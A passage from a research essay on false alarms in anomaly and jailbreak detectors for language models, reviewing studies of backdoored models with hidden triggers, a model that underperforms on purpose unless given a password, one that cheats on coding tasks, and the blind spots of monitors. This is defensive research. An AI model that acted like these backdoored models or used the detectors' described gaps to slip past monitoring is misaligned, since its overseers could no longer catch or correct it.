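3. Flag the input if any similarity falls outside its recorded range by more than 0.01.
4. Widen the range to include the new value.

This might separate refusals from a backdoor. Suppose that refusals push the activations along one direction, to a similarity of 0.6, and the backdoor pushes them along another, to 0.4. Suppose also that the recorded range for the first direction reaches 0.65, because a few WildChat users asked for something harmful, and that the range for the second stops at 0.1, because nobody typed the trigger. The refusal then falls within its range and passes, while the backdoor is flagged even though it is the smaller change.

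The weights also help show which directions matter, which the Mahalanobis distance can't determine from normal data alone. Llama 2 7B has 4,096 activation values per layer, and this method monitors 40 directions, about 1% of the total, so novelty in the remaining dimensions can't raise an alarm. But the base model may also use the monitored directions, and the method measures the whole activation along each one, not just the part that fine-tuning added. A harmless input could therefore leave the range for reasons unrelated to fine-tuning.

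Detection is very good for most of the backdoors. The table shows the share of triggered prompts flagged by the time the model finishes its answer, and the false positive rates on held-out chats and exam questions.

| How the backdoor got in | Triggered cases flagged | False alarms, chats | False alarms, exam questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-rank fine-tuning, four backdoors | 100% | 0.20–0.42% | 0.20–0.39% |
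| Low-rank fine-tuning, any of three triggers | 66.7% | 0.24% | 0.33% |
| Full fine-tuning, single trigger | 100% | 0.56% | 0.12% |
| Full fine-tuning, two triggers needed together | 100% | 0.59% | 0.10% |
| Full fine-tuning, either of two triggers | 93.3% | 0.60% | 0.07% |
| Poisoned human feedback (trojan1–5) | 99.8% | 0.70% | 0.26% |

The researchers attribute the 66.7% to trigger words such as "2024" and "OpenAI", which were common in the calibration chats and so had already widened the ranges. When they retrained that model with rarer trigger words, the share flagged before the model began its answer rose from 27% to 53%. The share flagged by the end of the answer rose only to 70%, so common trigger words probably weren't the whole problem.

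Subtracting the base model matters on trojan1. When the researchers applied the same decomposition to the tuned weights alone, the method caught 7% of attacks on trojan1 while flagging about 10% of ordinary chats, which is no better than flagging at random. It still caught every attack on trojan2 and trojan5.

Zhong and Raghunathan also derive a bound on false alarms. After $n-1$ ordinary chats, the next one has a probability of $1/n$ of setting a new maximum along a given direction and $1/n$ of setting a new minimum. With $t$ recorded ranges, the false positive rate is therefore at most

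$$\frac{2t}{n}$$

In Llama 2 7B, the method monitors 1,160 directions across 29 layers and keeps separate ranges for the user's tokens and the model's, for a total of 2,320 ranges. With 45,000 calibration chats, the bound on the false alarm rate is about 10%. The measured rates are far lower, probably because an odd chat tends to fall outside several ranges at once and because of the 0.01 margin.

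Like Gao's guarantee, this bound does not cover benign novelty. The results on exam questions are some evidence that the method still avoids false alarms on novel, benign inputs. Harmful requests without a trigger would be a stronger test, since the baseline did so badly on them, but the main results give false positive rates only for chats and exam questions. The method plausibly does much better than the baseline on these requests, for the reason in the example. If so, that is partly because the calibration chats contain enough harmful requests to widen the right ranges.

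Rare but harmless skills could still cause false alarms. When the researchers examined ordinary instruction-tuned models with no known backdoor, they found directions associated with refusals, marketing copy, emoji and prompts for the image generator Midjourney, all of which the models had learned from fine-tuning. If a company's calibration chats never mentioned image generation, the first employee to ask for a Midjourney prompt might well set off the alarm.

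Step 4 would then stop similar requests from raising the alarm again, much as Xu's routine does by adding harmless mechanisms to a list. Unlike Xu's routine, step 4 doesn't require a reviewer's approval, so the first use of a backdoor would also widen the range, and the second may not raise an alarm. It would be safer to widen the range only after someone had checked the alarm.

### A reference that imitates the suspect

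The baseline failed because the two models differed in ways that had nothing to do with the backdoor. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, try to train those differences away. They take a public model that they assume to be clean and fine-tune it until its activations match the suspect's on WildChat prompts. With parameters $\theta$ for the reference, $N$ prompts and layers $l$, the training minimizes

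$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{x}\sum_{l} \big\lVert h_l^{\text{ref}(\theta)}(x) - h_l^{\text{suspect}}(x) \big\rVert^2$$

If the corpus contains no triggers, the reference should learn the suspect's ordinary behaviour, including any harmless habits from its training, but not the hidden one. What the reference then fails to reproduce on a new prompt becomes the anomaly score. The researchers use two versions, both taken at the last token of the prompt:

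$$s_2(x) = \sum_l \big\lVert h_l^{\text{ref}}(x) - h_l^{\text{suspect}}(x) \big\rVert$$

$$s_{\cos}(x) = \sum_l \Big(1 - \cos\big(h_l^{\text{ref}}(x),\, h_l^{\text{suspect}}(x)\big)\Big)$$

Euclidean distance measures the whole gap between the suspect model's activations and the reference model's, while the cosine score measures only their difference in direction. If the suspect's activations at some layer were (10, 0) and the reference's were (12, 0), the distance would be 2 and the cosine score 0. If the reference's were (9.8, 2) instead, the distance would still be about 2, but the cosine score would be 0.02.

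Haselhorst and colleagues tested 12 suspect models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Eight had backdoors, four of which the researchers had planted. Two were Chinese models that may censor political topics, one underperformed on purpose in multiple-choice tests unless the prompt contained a password, and one had learned to cheat on coding tasks. The researchers had a language model write 518 groups of ten ordinary prompts without giving it any information about the triggers.

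They report scores as $z$, the number of standard deviations above the average for ordinary prompts. A $z$ of 1.645 corresponds to a 5% false positive rate if those scores follow a bell curve. "Near misses" are prompts that resemble the trigger but don't meet its conditions. Here are the cosine results for seven of the suspects:

| Suspect | Trigger | Trigger prompts, $z$ | Near misses, $z$ |
|---|---|---|---|
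| Harry Potter | Obsessive love of the franchise | 204.3 | 3.7 |
| Sexist-not-racist | Openly racist prompts | 10.4 | 0.5 |
| Communism / DOJ | A federal employee asking for policy views | 7.0 | 3.7 |
| BEEAR-5 | Two passages of Shakespeare | 205.1 | 33.2 |
| trojan3 | A secret string | 64.6 | 8.2 |
| Gemma-2 | A password that stops it underperforming on multiple-choice tests | 26.3 | 3.4 |
| DeepSeek | Sensitive Chinese political topics | 0.9 | −0.3 |

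Trigger prompts scored above 1.645 on 11 of the 12 suspects and higher than near misses on all 12. But near misses also averaged above 1.645 on eight suspects. The researchers welcome this because their method is for an auditor who doesn't know the trigger and can use a high score for a question about Harry Potter as a clue. The same score is a false alarm for a monitor that judges each input in deployment.

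An alarm raised by an input that nearly matches the trigger may not be a mistake. Haselhorst and colleagues think the score mostly reflects the part of the suspect model that checks for the trigger. A near miss would then activate a process that the reference model lacks, but the result would be harmless, much as when Xu's model checks the date and finds that nothing has changed.

### Harmless prompts far from the trigger

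Both studies include trojan3 and trojan5, so their results show how a better reference can help. With the raw base model as reference, harmful requests without the trigger raised more alarms than attacks did. With the matched reference, prompts with the trigger scored 64.6 on trojan3 and 95.1 on trojan5, while groups of harmful requests without it mostly scored between 4 and 6. A suitable threshold would easily separate the two, but a threshold of 1.645 would flag both.

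Matching may not explain all of the improvement, because the starting model also changed. Haselhorst and colleagues started from the instruction-tuned version of Llama 2, which already refuses harmful requests. They still expected some disagreement, since any two models that learned to refuse separately will do so somewhat differently. They concede that they have no formal way to distinguish this kind of disagreement from tampering.

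For most other prompts, the evidence is encouraging. The researchers checked whether the groups related to one suspect's trigger also scored high on the other suspects. If questions about Harry Potter, for example, stood out merely because they were unlike the matching corpus, they should have stood out on every suspect. The trigger-related groups mostly did not score high on other suspects, and the exceptions were largely among models with backdoors that unlock harmful requests.

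This control covers only the trigger-related groups, and other groups can be unusual in other ways. The 5% threshold falls at about the 26th highest score among the 518 groups. The researchers counted between 1 and 12 relevant groups per suspect, so at least 14 of the top 26 had little to do with the hidden behaviour. This follows from setting the threshold at 5%. A higher score threshold would remove most of these groups, but a developer would have to choose it without knowing how high the real trigger scores.

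In a smaller experiment, the researchers moved further from ordinary prompts by having the Harry Potter model generate 512 short texts without a prompt and scoring them all. The string "13427" ranked first, a question about *Goblet of Fire* second, and a statement of arithmetic third. Only the question was related to the backdoor, and Haselhorst and colleagues call the other two essentially noise. I think the high rank of these two is the clearest sign in this study that the novelty problem remains, because a bare number is harmless but unlike nearly everything people type to a chatbot.

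### Finding a suitable reference

A reference model from another family seems to give much worse results. When Haselhorst and colleagues used Llama 3.1 8B to imitate two of their backdoored Qwen models, the cosine score for trigger prompts fell from 10.4 to 3.0 on one and from 7.7 to 4.0 on the other. Many of the ten highest-scoring groups had been relevant, but now few or none were, because irrelevant differences between the models had taken their places.

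An earlier version of the same model is a closer match, but comparing with it only reveals what later training added. If somebody poisoned the base model's training data, both versions have the backdoor and the gap between them may be close to zero. Using a still earlier version covers more of the training but also introduces more harmless differences, as the refusals in trojan1 to trojan5 showed. The comparison therefore works best when a developer suspects a particular batch of fine-tuning data. It is harder to use if the concern is that a model began scheming at some unknown point in training, because no earlier version is obviously clean.

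Two clean versions of a model can differ in ways that look suspicious. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) searches for trigger words by measuring how strongly a weight difference acts on each word in the vocabulary. Two unrelated clean fine-tunes of one base model gave scores that correlated at 0.78, so most of what the raw measurement picks up is unrelated to backdoors. The method therefore needs several clean fine-tunes to estimate how much such models usually differ on each word. It still flagged two of six clean models, both trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate. Rescaling the weight differences to a common size removed both false alarms. The method judges whole models rather than individual inputs, but these results suggest that a single reference model is a poor guide to normal differences.

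Harmless inputs may also affect the two versions differently. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compares models before and after fine-tuning on a narrow subject. The activations differed even on the first few words of random web text, and the difference revealed the subject. A model trained on false facts about baking showed traces of cookery on text unrelated to food. Calibration can correct for a shift that is the same on every input. A bigger concern is that test models with narrowly trained backdoors may be easier to catch than models from a normal training run, because mixing ordinary text into the training data mostly removed the traces. Haselhorst and colleagues used 90% ordinary data for their backdoors, which should reduce this problem.

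Another risk of activation matching is that the reference might learn the hidden behaviour. *Beyond Owls* (2026) describes a model with a backdoor that made it answer in French whenever a prompt included a female name. A second copy of the same base model picked up the backdoor by training only on the first model's continuations of number sequences. The copy needed 90,000 examples when trained on the full probabilities for each next word, and about 3.4 million when trained on only the chosen words. Activations carry even more information than those probabilities, so matching them could conceivably transfer a backdoor too.

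Other evidence suggests that the reference may not learn the backdoor. In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026), a backdoor that caused refusals did not transfer through number sequences, perhaps because a behaviour that depends on a rare trigger leaves little trace in other outputs. Starting from an unrelated model may not prevent transfer, however, since *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports that models can pass on preferences in this way without sharing initial weights or an architecture. In Haselhorst and colleagues' experiments, the signal stayed strong as matching continued, though for some backdoors it fell slightly after 10,000 examples. A reference that learned the backdoor would cause missed attacks rather than false alarms. But the risk could make a developer hesitate to match for longer or on more data, which is the natural way to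 reduce harmless differences.

### When the corpus is narrow

Haselhorst and colleagues always matched on WildChat, which covers many subjects and languages. A developer with a more specialized model might have only a narrow set of trusted prompts, as in the quirky benchmarks, where every trusted question is easy.

Suppose the developer trains a reference model to match a quirky model's activations on Alice's easy sums, until the gap between the two models is 0.1. On Alice's hard sums, the gap might still be 0.1 if the reference has learned to add the way the quirky model does. It might rise to 2 if the reference has learned to match the activations only for small numbers. In that case, a threshold of 0.2, set on the easy sums, would flag every hard sum and produce the false alarms that the comparison was meant to remove.

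Without any matching, the gap on hard sums might be smaller, because both models would still add the way their common ancestor did. But the comparison would also pick up everything else fine-tuning changed, such as the habit of answering in Alice's style. Neither study tested this kind of shift. A simple test would be to match one reference on easy sums alone and another on both easy and hard sums, then compare how many of Alice's remaining hard sums are flagged with each reference.

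## Whether examples of varied harmless inputs reduce false alarms

If a detector fitted to easy sums flags every hard sum, adding hard sums to the trusted set should reduce those false alarms. It is less clear whether this would also reduce false alarms on emails, or on any other harmless input that nobody thought to collect.

The best measurements come from detectors of malicious prompts, which researchers have tested on harmless prompts from entirely new sources. These results apply to mechanistic anomaly detection only by analogy, because a malicious prompt doesn't necessarily make the model work in an unusual way. A model that refuses to explain bomb-making may be doing exactly what it did on the trusted set, while an innocent question about the weather could set off a backdoor. But many of these detectors use the same kinds of activations and distances as mechanistic anomaly detectors,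 and they too have to distinguish new kinds of harmless input from bad ones.

### Medical questions that looked like attacks

JailDAM is a detector for models that accept images as well as text. Like most MAD detectors, it is "one-class", meaning it learns only from normal examples. It trains a small network to compress and reconstruct features of harmless inputs, then flags any input whose features the network reconstructs badly.

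In *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring*, Hua, Li and colleagues (2026) trained JailDAM on 80% of MM-Vet, a set of general questions about images. They tested it on attacks mixed with the remaining 20%, then added harmless inputs from two new sources, one of questions about medical images and one of text-only instructions.

| Harmless test inputs | AUROC | Attacks caught | Flags that were correct |
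|---|---|---|---|
| Same source as training | 0.913 | 97.6% | 94.9% |
| Two new sources added | 0.706 | 94.5% | 56.9% |

The last column makes the damage look worse than it was, because the second test also had a larger share of harmless inputs. But the AUROC, which doesn't depend on that share in this way, also fell a lot.

The medical questions were the main source of false alarms. They looked slightly more anomalous than the attacks, with an average reconstruction error of 0.166, compared with 0.158 for attacks and 0.099 for familiar harmless inputs. The text-only instructions were just as new to the detector, but their errors stayed low.

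### Comparing two distances

Hua and colleagues conclude that one-class detectors confuse unseen harmless inputs with malicious ones. Their remedy is contrastive scoring, which also measures how close an input is to known attacks:

$$s(x) = \min_{b}\, d_b(x) \;-\; \min_{m}\, d_m(x)$$

Here $d_b$ is the Mahalanobis distance to one group of harmless examples, and $d_m$ is the distance to one group of malicious examples. The score uses the nearest group of each kind, and a high score means the input is suspicious. A second version instead uses the distances to the 50th nearest harmless example and the 50th nearest malicious example.

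In a made-up example, the harmless average is at (0, 0) and the malicious average is at (5, 0), with a spread of 1 in both directions for each group.

| Input | Position | Distance to harmless | Distance to malicious | Contrastive score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary question | (0, 1) | 1.0 | 5.1 | −4.1 |
| Medical question | (0, 6) | 6.0 | 7.8 | −1.8 |
| Familiar attack | (5, 1) | 5.1 | 1.0 | 4.1 |
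| New kind of attack | (0, −7) | 7.0 | 8.6 | −1.6 |

A one-class detector uses only the distance to the harmless group. With a threshold of 3, it flags the medical question and ranks it above the familiar attack. The contrastive score, with a threshold of 0, clears the medical question and still catches the familiar attack. But it also clears the new attack, which is far from everything and scores almost the same as the medical question.

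The detector would also flag the medical question if the malicious examples varied twice as much in the second direction, because the question would then be only 5.8 from them and its score would rise to about 0.2. If the harmless examples also had a spread of 2 in that direction, the question would be 3 from them and score −2.8, so the detector would clear it. Contrastive scoring therefore still needs varied harmless data.

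### The false alarms that remained

For their main test, Hua and colleagues took the harmless test prompts from sources that were absent from training.

| | Harmless prompts | Malicious prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Alpaca (500), OpenAssistant (282), MM-Vet (218) | AdvBench (300), DAN (150), two attack types from JailbreakV-28K (550) |
| Testing | XSTest (250), FigTxt (300), VizWiz (450) | XSTest (200), FigTxt (350), VAE (200), a third attack type from JailbreakV-28K (150) |

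They ran both the original JailDAM and a contrastive version, which trains a second network on malicious inputs and compares the two reconstruction errors. They also computed their own two scores from activations in the middle layers of the vision-language models LLaVA and Qwen2.5-VL. Before scoring, a small network compresses these activations from thousands of numbers to 256. They train this network to place examples from the same dataset close together and to push harmless and malicious examples apart.

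| Detector | False positive rate | Attacks caught | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| JailDAM, one-class | 27.1% | 70.6% | 0.789 |
| JailDAM, contrastive | 24.4% | 93.4% | 0.915 |
| Nearest neighbours, LLaVA layer 16 | 10.1% | 94.1% | 0.977 |
| Mahalanobis, LLaVA layer 16 | 15.2% | 97.2% | 0.986 |
| Nearest neighbours, Qwen layer 21 | 17.8% | 96.1% | 0.963 |
| Mahalanobis, Qwen layer 22 | 24.2% | 98.2% | 0.981 |

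The two JailDAM rows give the cleanest comparison, since both versions use the same features, from a separate image-and-text model called CLIP. Contrastive scoring caught more attacks but barely reduced false alarms. A stricter threshold could have given up some of that gain for fewer false alarms. If the scores follow bell curves of equal spread, a threshold that caught only 70.6% of attacks, as the original version did, would flag roughly 5% to 8% of harmless prompts. That is a real improvement, but it depends on finding the right threshold.

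The last row shows how hard that can be. An AUROC of 0.981 is very good, but the detector still flagged almost a quarter of the harmless prompts. The researchers had set its threshold on held-out examples from the training sources, and that threshold did not suit the new sources. They suggest that a company could calibrate the threshold to keep false alarms below 1%, but the company would face the same problem with new kinds of prompt.

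These rates may be higher than ordinary traffic would produce, because XSTest contains harmless prompts that deliberately use alarming words. They also varied a lot between training runs. The 10.1% is an average over 20 runs with a standard deviation of 6.1 percentage points, and the best run reached 1.7%. Hua and colleagues attribute this variation to the compressing network, which has about a million parameters but was trained on only 2,000 examples, and they expect more data to reduce the variation.

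### Leaving out one source at a time

Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, measured the effect of new sources more systematically. The study combines 18 datasets, totaling 105,000 prompts, and trains a simple classifier on a language model's activations to separate malicious prompts from harmless ones. It then repeats the training with each dataset left out in turn and tests the classifier on that dataset.

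On Llama 3.1 8B, the AUROC was 0.996 on test prompts from the training datasets and 0.912 on prompts from a dataset left out of training. Across four models, the drop ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points. Missed attacks probably account for most of the drop. The classifier correctly classified 94.2% of prompts from harmless datasets it had never seen, but it caught only about 62% to 71% of the harmful requests, jailbreaks and hidden instructions in unseen attack datasets.

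The false alarms came mostly from a few sources. The table also includes a simpler detector that compares Mahalanobis distances from the harmless and malicious averages, much as contrastive scoring does.

| Harmless dataset left out | Trained classifier | Mahalanobis comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Dolly (instructions) | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| OpenOrca (instructions) | 2.0% | 0.5% |
| SoftAge (prompt engineering) | 4.9% | 1.9% |
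| 10k Prompts (varied prompts) | 7.6% | 4.5% |
| Enron (office emails) | 17.4% | 7.3% |

When the training data included Enron emails, the classifier flagged 0.8% of new Enron emails. Leaving them out raised that rate about twentyfold. I suspect this is because two of the attack datasets hide malicious instructions in emails, so without the Enron emails, most emails in the training data were attacks. If so, harmless examples matter most in formats where attacks are already common.

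The Mahalanobis comparison raised fewer false alarms on every source, but on a dataset of email attacks it caught only 34%, while the trained classifier caught 71%. Some of the comparison's advantage may therefore come from flagging fewer inputs overall.

In a nearly direct test of whether variety helps, Fomin also left out all five harmless-only datasets at once. The false positive rate on them rose from 5.8% to 9.5%, so harmless examples from *other* sources had prevented nearly two-fifths of the false alarms. The benefit of variety could be larger, because the mixed datasets still supplied some harmless prompts in both cases.

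Another study suggests a larger effect. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on activations from the same Llama model, with the instruction dataset Alpaca as the only harmless source. These classifiers flagged 5.8% or 14.0% of Dolly's prompts, depending on the malicious dataset, compared with 0.4% in Fomin's study. The studies used different classifiers and attacks, so variety in the harmless data may not explain the whole gap. Fomin also found some identical prompts across the harmless datasets, so Dolly may not have been entirely new in that study.

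### Bread instead of bombs

More harmless data won't help much if it differs from the bad data in some superficial way. Wang and colleagues tested this by asking a language model to make malicious prompts harmless while keeping their form. For instance, "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread".

A classifier trained on Alpaca and AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, used Llama's activations to classify familiar prompts with 99.5% accuracy. It flagged 79% of the harmless rewrites of AdvBench, but only 4% after the researchers paraphrased them. The classifier seems to have learned to recognize AdvBench's phrasing. Classifiers of this kind also flagged 40% to 80% of XSTest's safe prompts, such as a question about how to kill a Python process.

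A developer who wants fewer false alarms should therefore collect harmless examples that resemble the harmful ones in wording and format. A thousand requests for recipes, phrased like AdvBench's harmful requests, would probably help more than another ten thousand ordinary instructions. This is harder in mechanistic anomaly detection, because the developer doesn't know in advance what the anomaly will look like.

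Removing information about a prompt's source doesn't work either. Fomin could identify a prompt's dataset from the same activations with 89.1% accuracy. Removing the 16 directions that best predicted the dataset lowered attack-detection accuracy on unseen datasets by 1.75 percentage points, while removing 16 random directions made almost no difference. Some of the information that distinguishes sources evidently also helps distinguish attacks. Six other standard remedies also failed to close the gap.

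David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, recover part of the loss by adding a short instruction after the user's message that asks the model to classify the message, then reading the activations at that point. This raised the average AUROC on unseen datasets by up to about 4 percentage points. Asking for the meaningless labels "A" and "B" worked about as well as asking for "malicious" and "benign".

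### Ignoring novelty that doesn't matter

No one can collect examples of every harmless topic, but a detector might be able to ignore topics. In *Hiding in Plain Text*, Farzam, Behabahani and colleagues (2026) split a prompt into its goal (what the user wants) and its framing (how the user presents the request). A request for a film scene that explains how to cheat in an exam has the same goal as a direct request for that explanation, but a different framing.

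The researchers generated pairs of prompts that share either a goal or a framing, but not both. They used these pairs to train a small network that turns a language model's activations into two lists of numbers, one for goal and one for framing. Their detector uses only the framing list. It fits a statistical model to the lists from about 1,200 harmless prompts, discards the directions that account for 80% of their variation, and flags a new prompt if it is unusual in the remaining directions.

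The detector only partly separated framing from goal, a separation that should let harmless questions on new subjects pass. On Llama 3 8B, the framing explained 22% of the variation in the framing list, and the goal explained 18%. The version that reads the final layer had accuracies from 0.58 to 0.82 on eight models, with the lowest on Llama 2 7B. If half the test prompts were attacks, the published accuracy and F1 score (which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of flags that were correct) for Llama 2 7B would imply that the detector flagged about 80% of harmless prompts. The researchers had aimed for 5%. A version that uses harmful examples to choose the layer did better, with accuracies from 0.74 to 0.94.

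Even with perfect separation, a detector could still flag a harmless request, such as a novelist asking for help with a heist scene, because its framing is new.

Image recognition researchers had a similar argument earlier. According to *ImageNet-OOD*, a 2020 method called Generalized ODIN treated every image with a changed appearance as an anomaly. The full-spectrum benchmarks, including *OpenOOD v1.5*, later counted such images as normal if they showed familiar objects. Researchers can run these tests on large collections such as ImageNet-Sketch, which has 50,000 sketches of the objects that standard classifiers learn from photographs.

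*Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* proposes a score that compares how unusual an image is overall with how unusual its style is, so that a change of style alone largely cancels out. Like the framing detector, the score requires someone to decide beforehand which kind of novelty is harmless. That is fairly easy for photographs of dogs, but nobody has a comparable list of the harmless ways a language model's activations can change.

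### What the extra examples cost

Contrastive scoring needs examples of bad behaviour, but mechanistic anomaly detection was meant to work without them. Hua and colleagues tested their detectors on attacks spread over several turns of conversation, in which each request looks innocent. Both versions failed to detect these attacks without examples of them, but improved dramatically with only 5 to 10.

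That is encouraging for a company that sees new jailbreaks every week and can add each one to its collection. It is much less useful against a model that acts against its owners' interests only once. A developer could plant backdoors in test models and use their activations as the malicious group, but activations from a real case might not resemble them at all, and the detector could then classify it as harmless, along with the medical questions.

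A broad trusted set can also hide anomalies, even without contrastive scoring. Suppose trusted sums lie around 0 along some direction and trusted emails around 10, each with a spread of 1. If there are equally many of each, the overall average is 5 and the overall spread is about 5.1. An anomaly at 5 scores 0 if the score is its distance from the overall average, though it is 5 spreads from the average of either group. Measuring the distance to the nearest group avoids this. When Hua and colleagues divided the harmless examples into eight clusters instead of grouping them by dataset, and treated the attacks as a single cluster, accuracy rose from 90.9% to 92.2%. They left this out of their main results because they had found it by looking at the test data.

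Adding more sources also means checking more data, because the detector will accept any bad mechanism that goes unnoticed in a new batch of emails, for example. Zhong and Raghunathan's detector missed some backdoor triggers because of common words in the calibration chats.

All of this concerns harmless new inputs. Adding a million emails to the trusted set would not make the AI's clever defence of the diamond any more familiar. The vault's owner could stage robberies in a simulation and add the AI's responses to the trusted set, but the detector would still flag a defence that the AI first invents during a real robbery.
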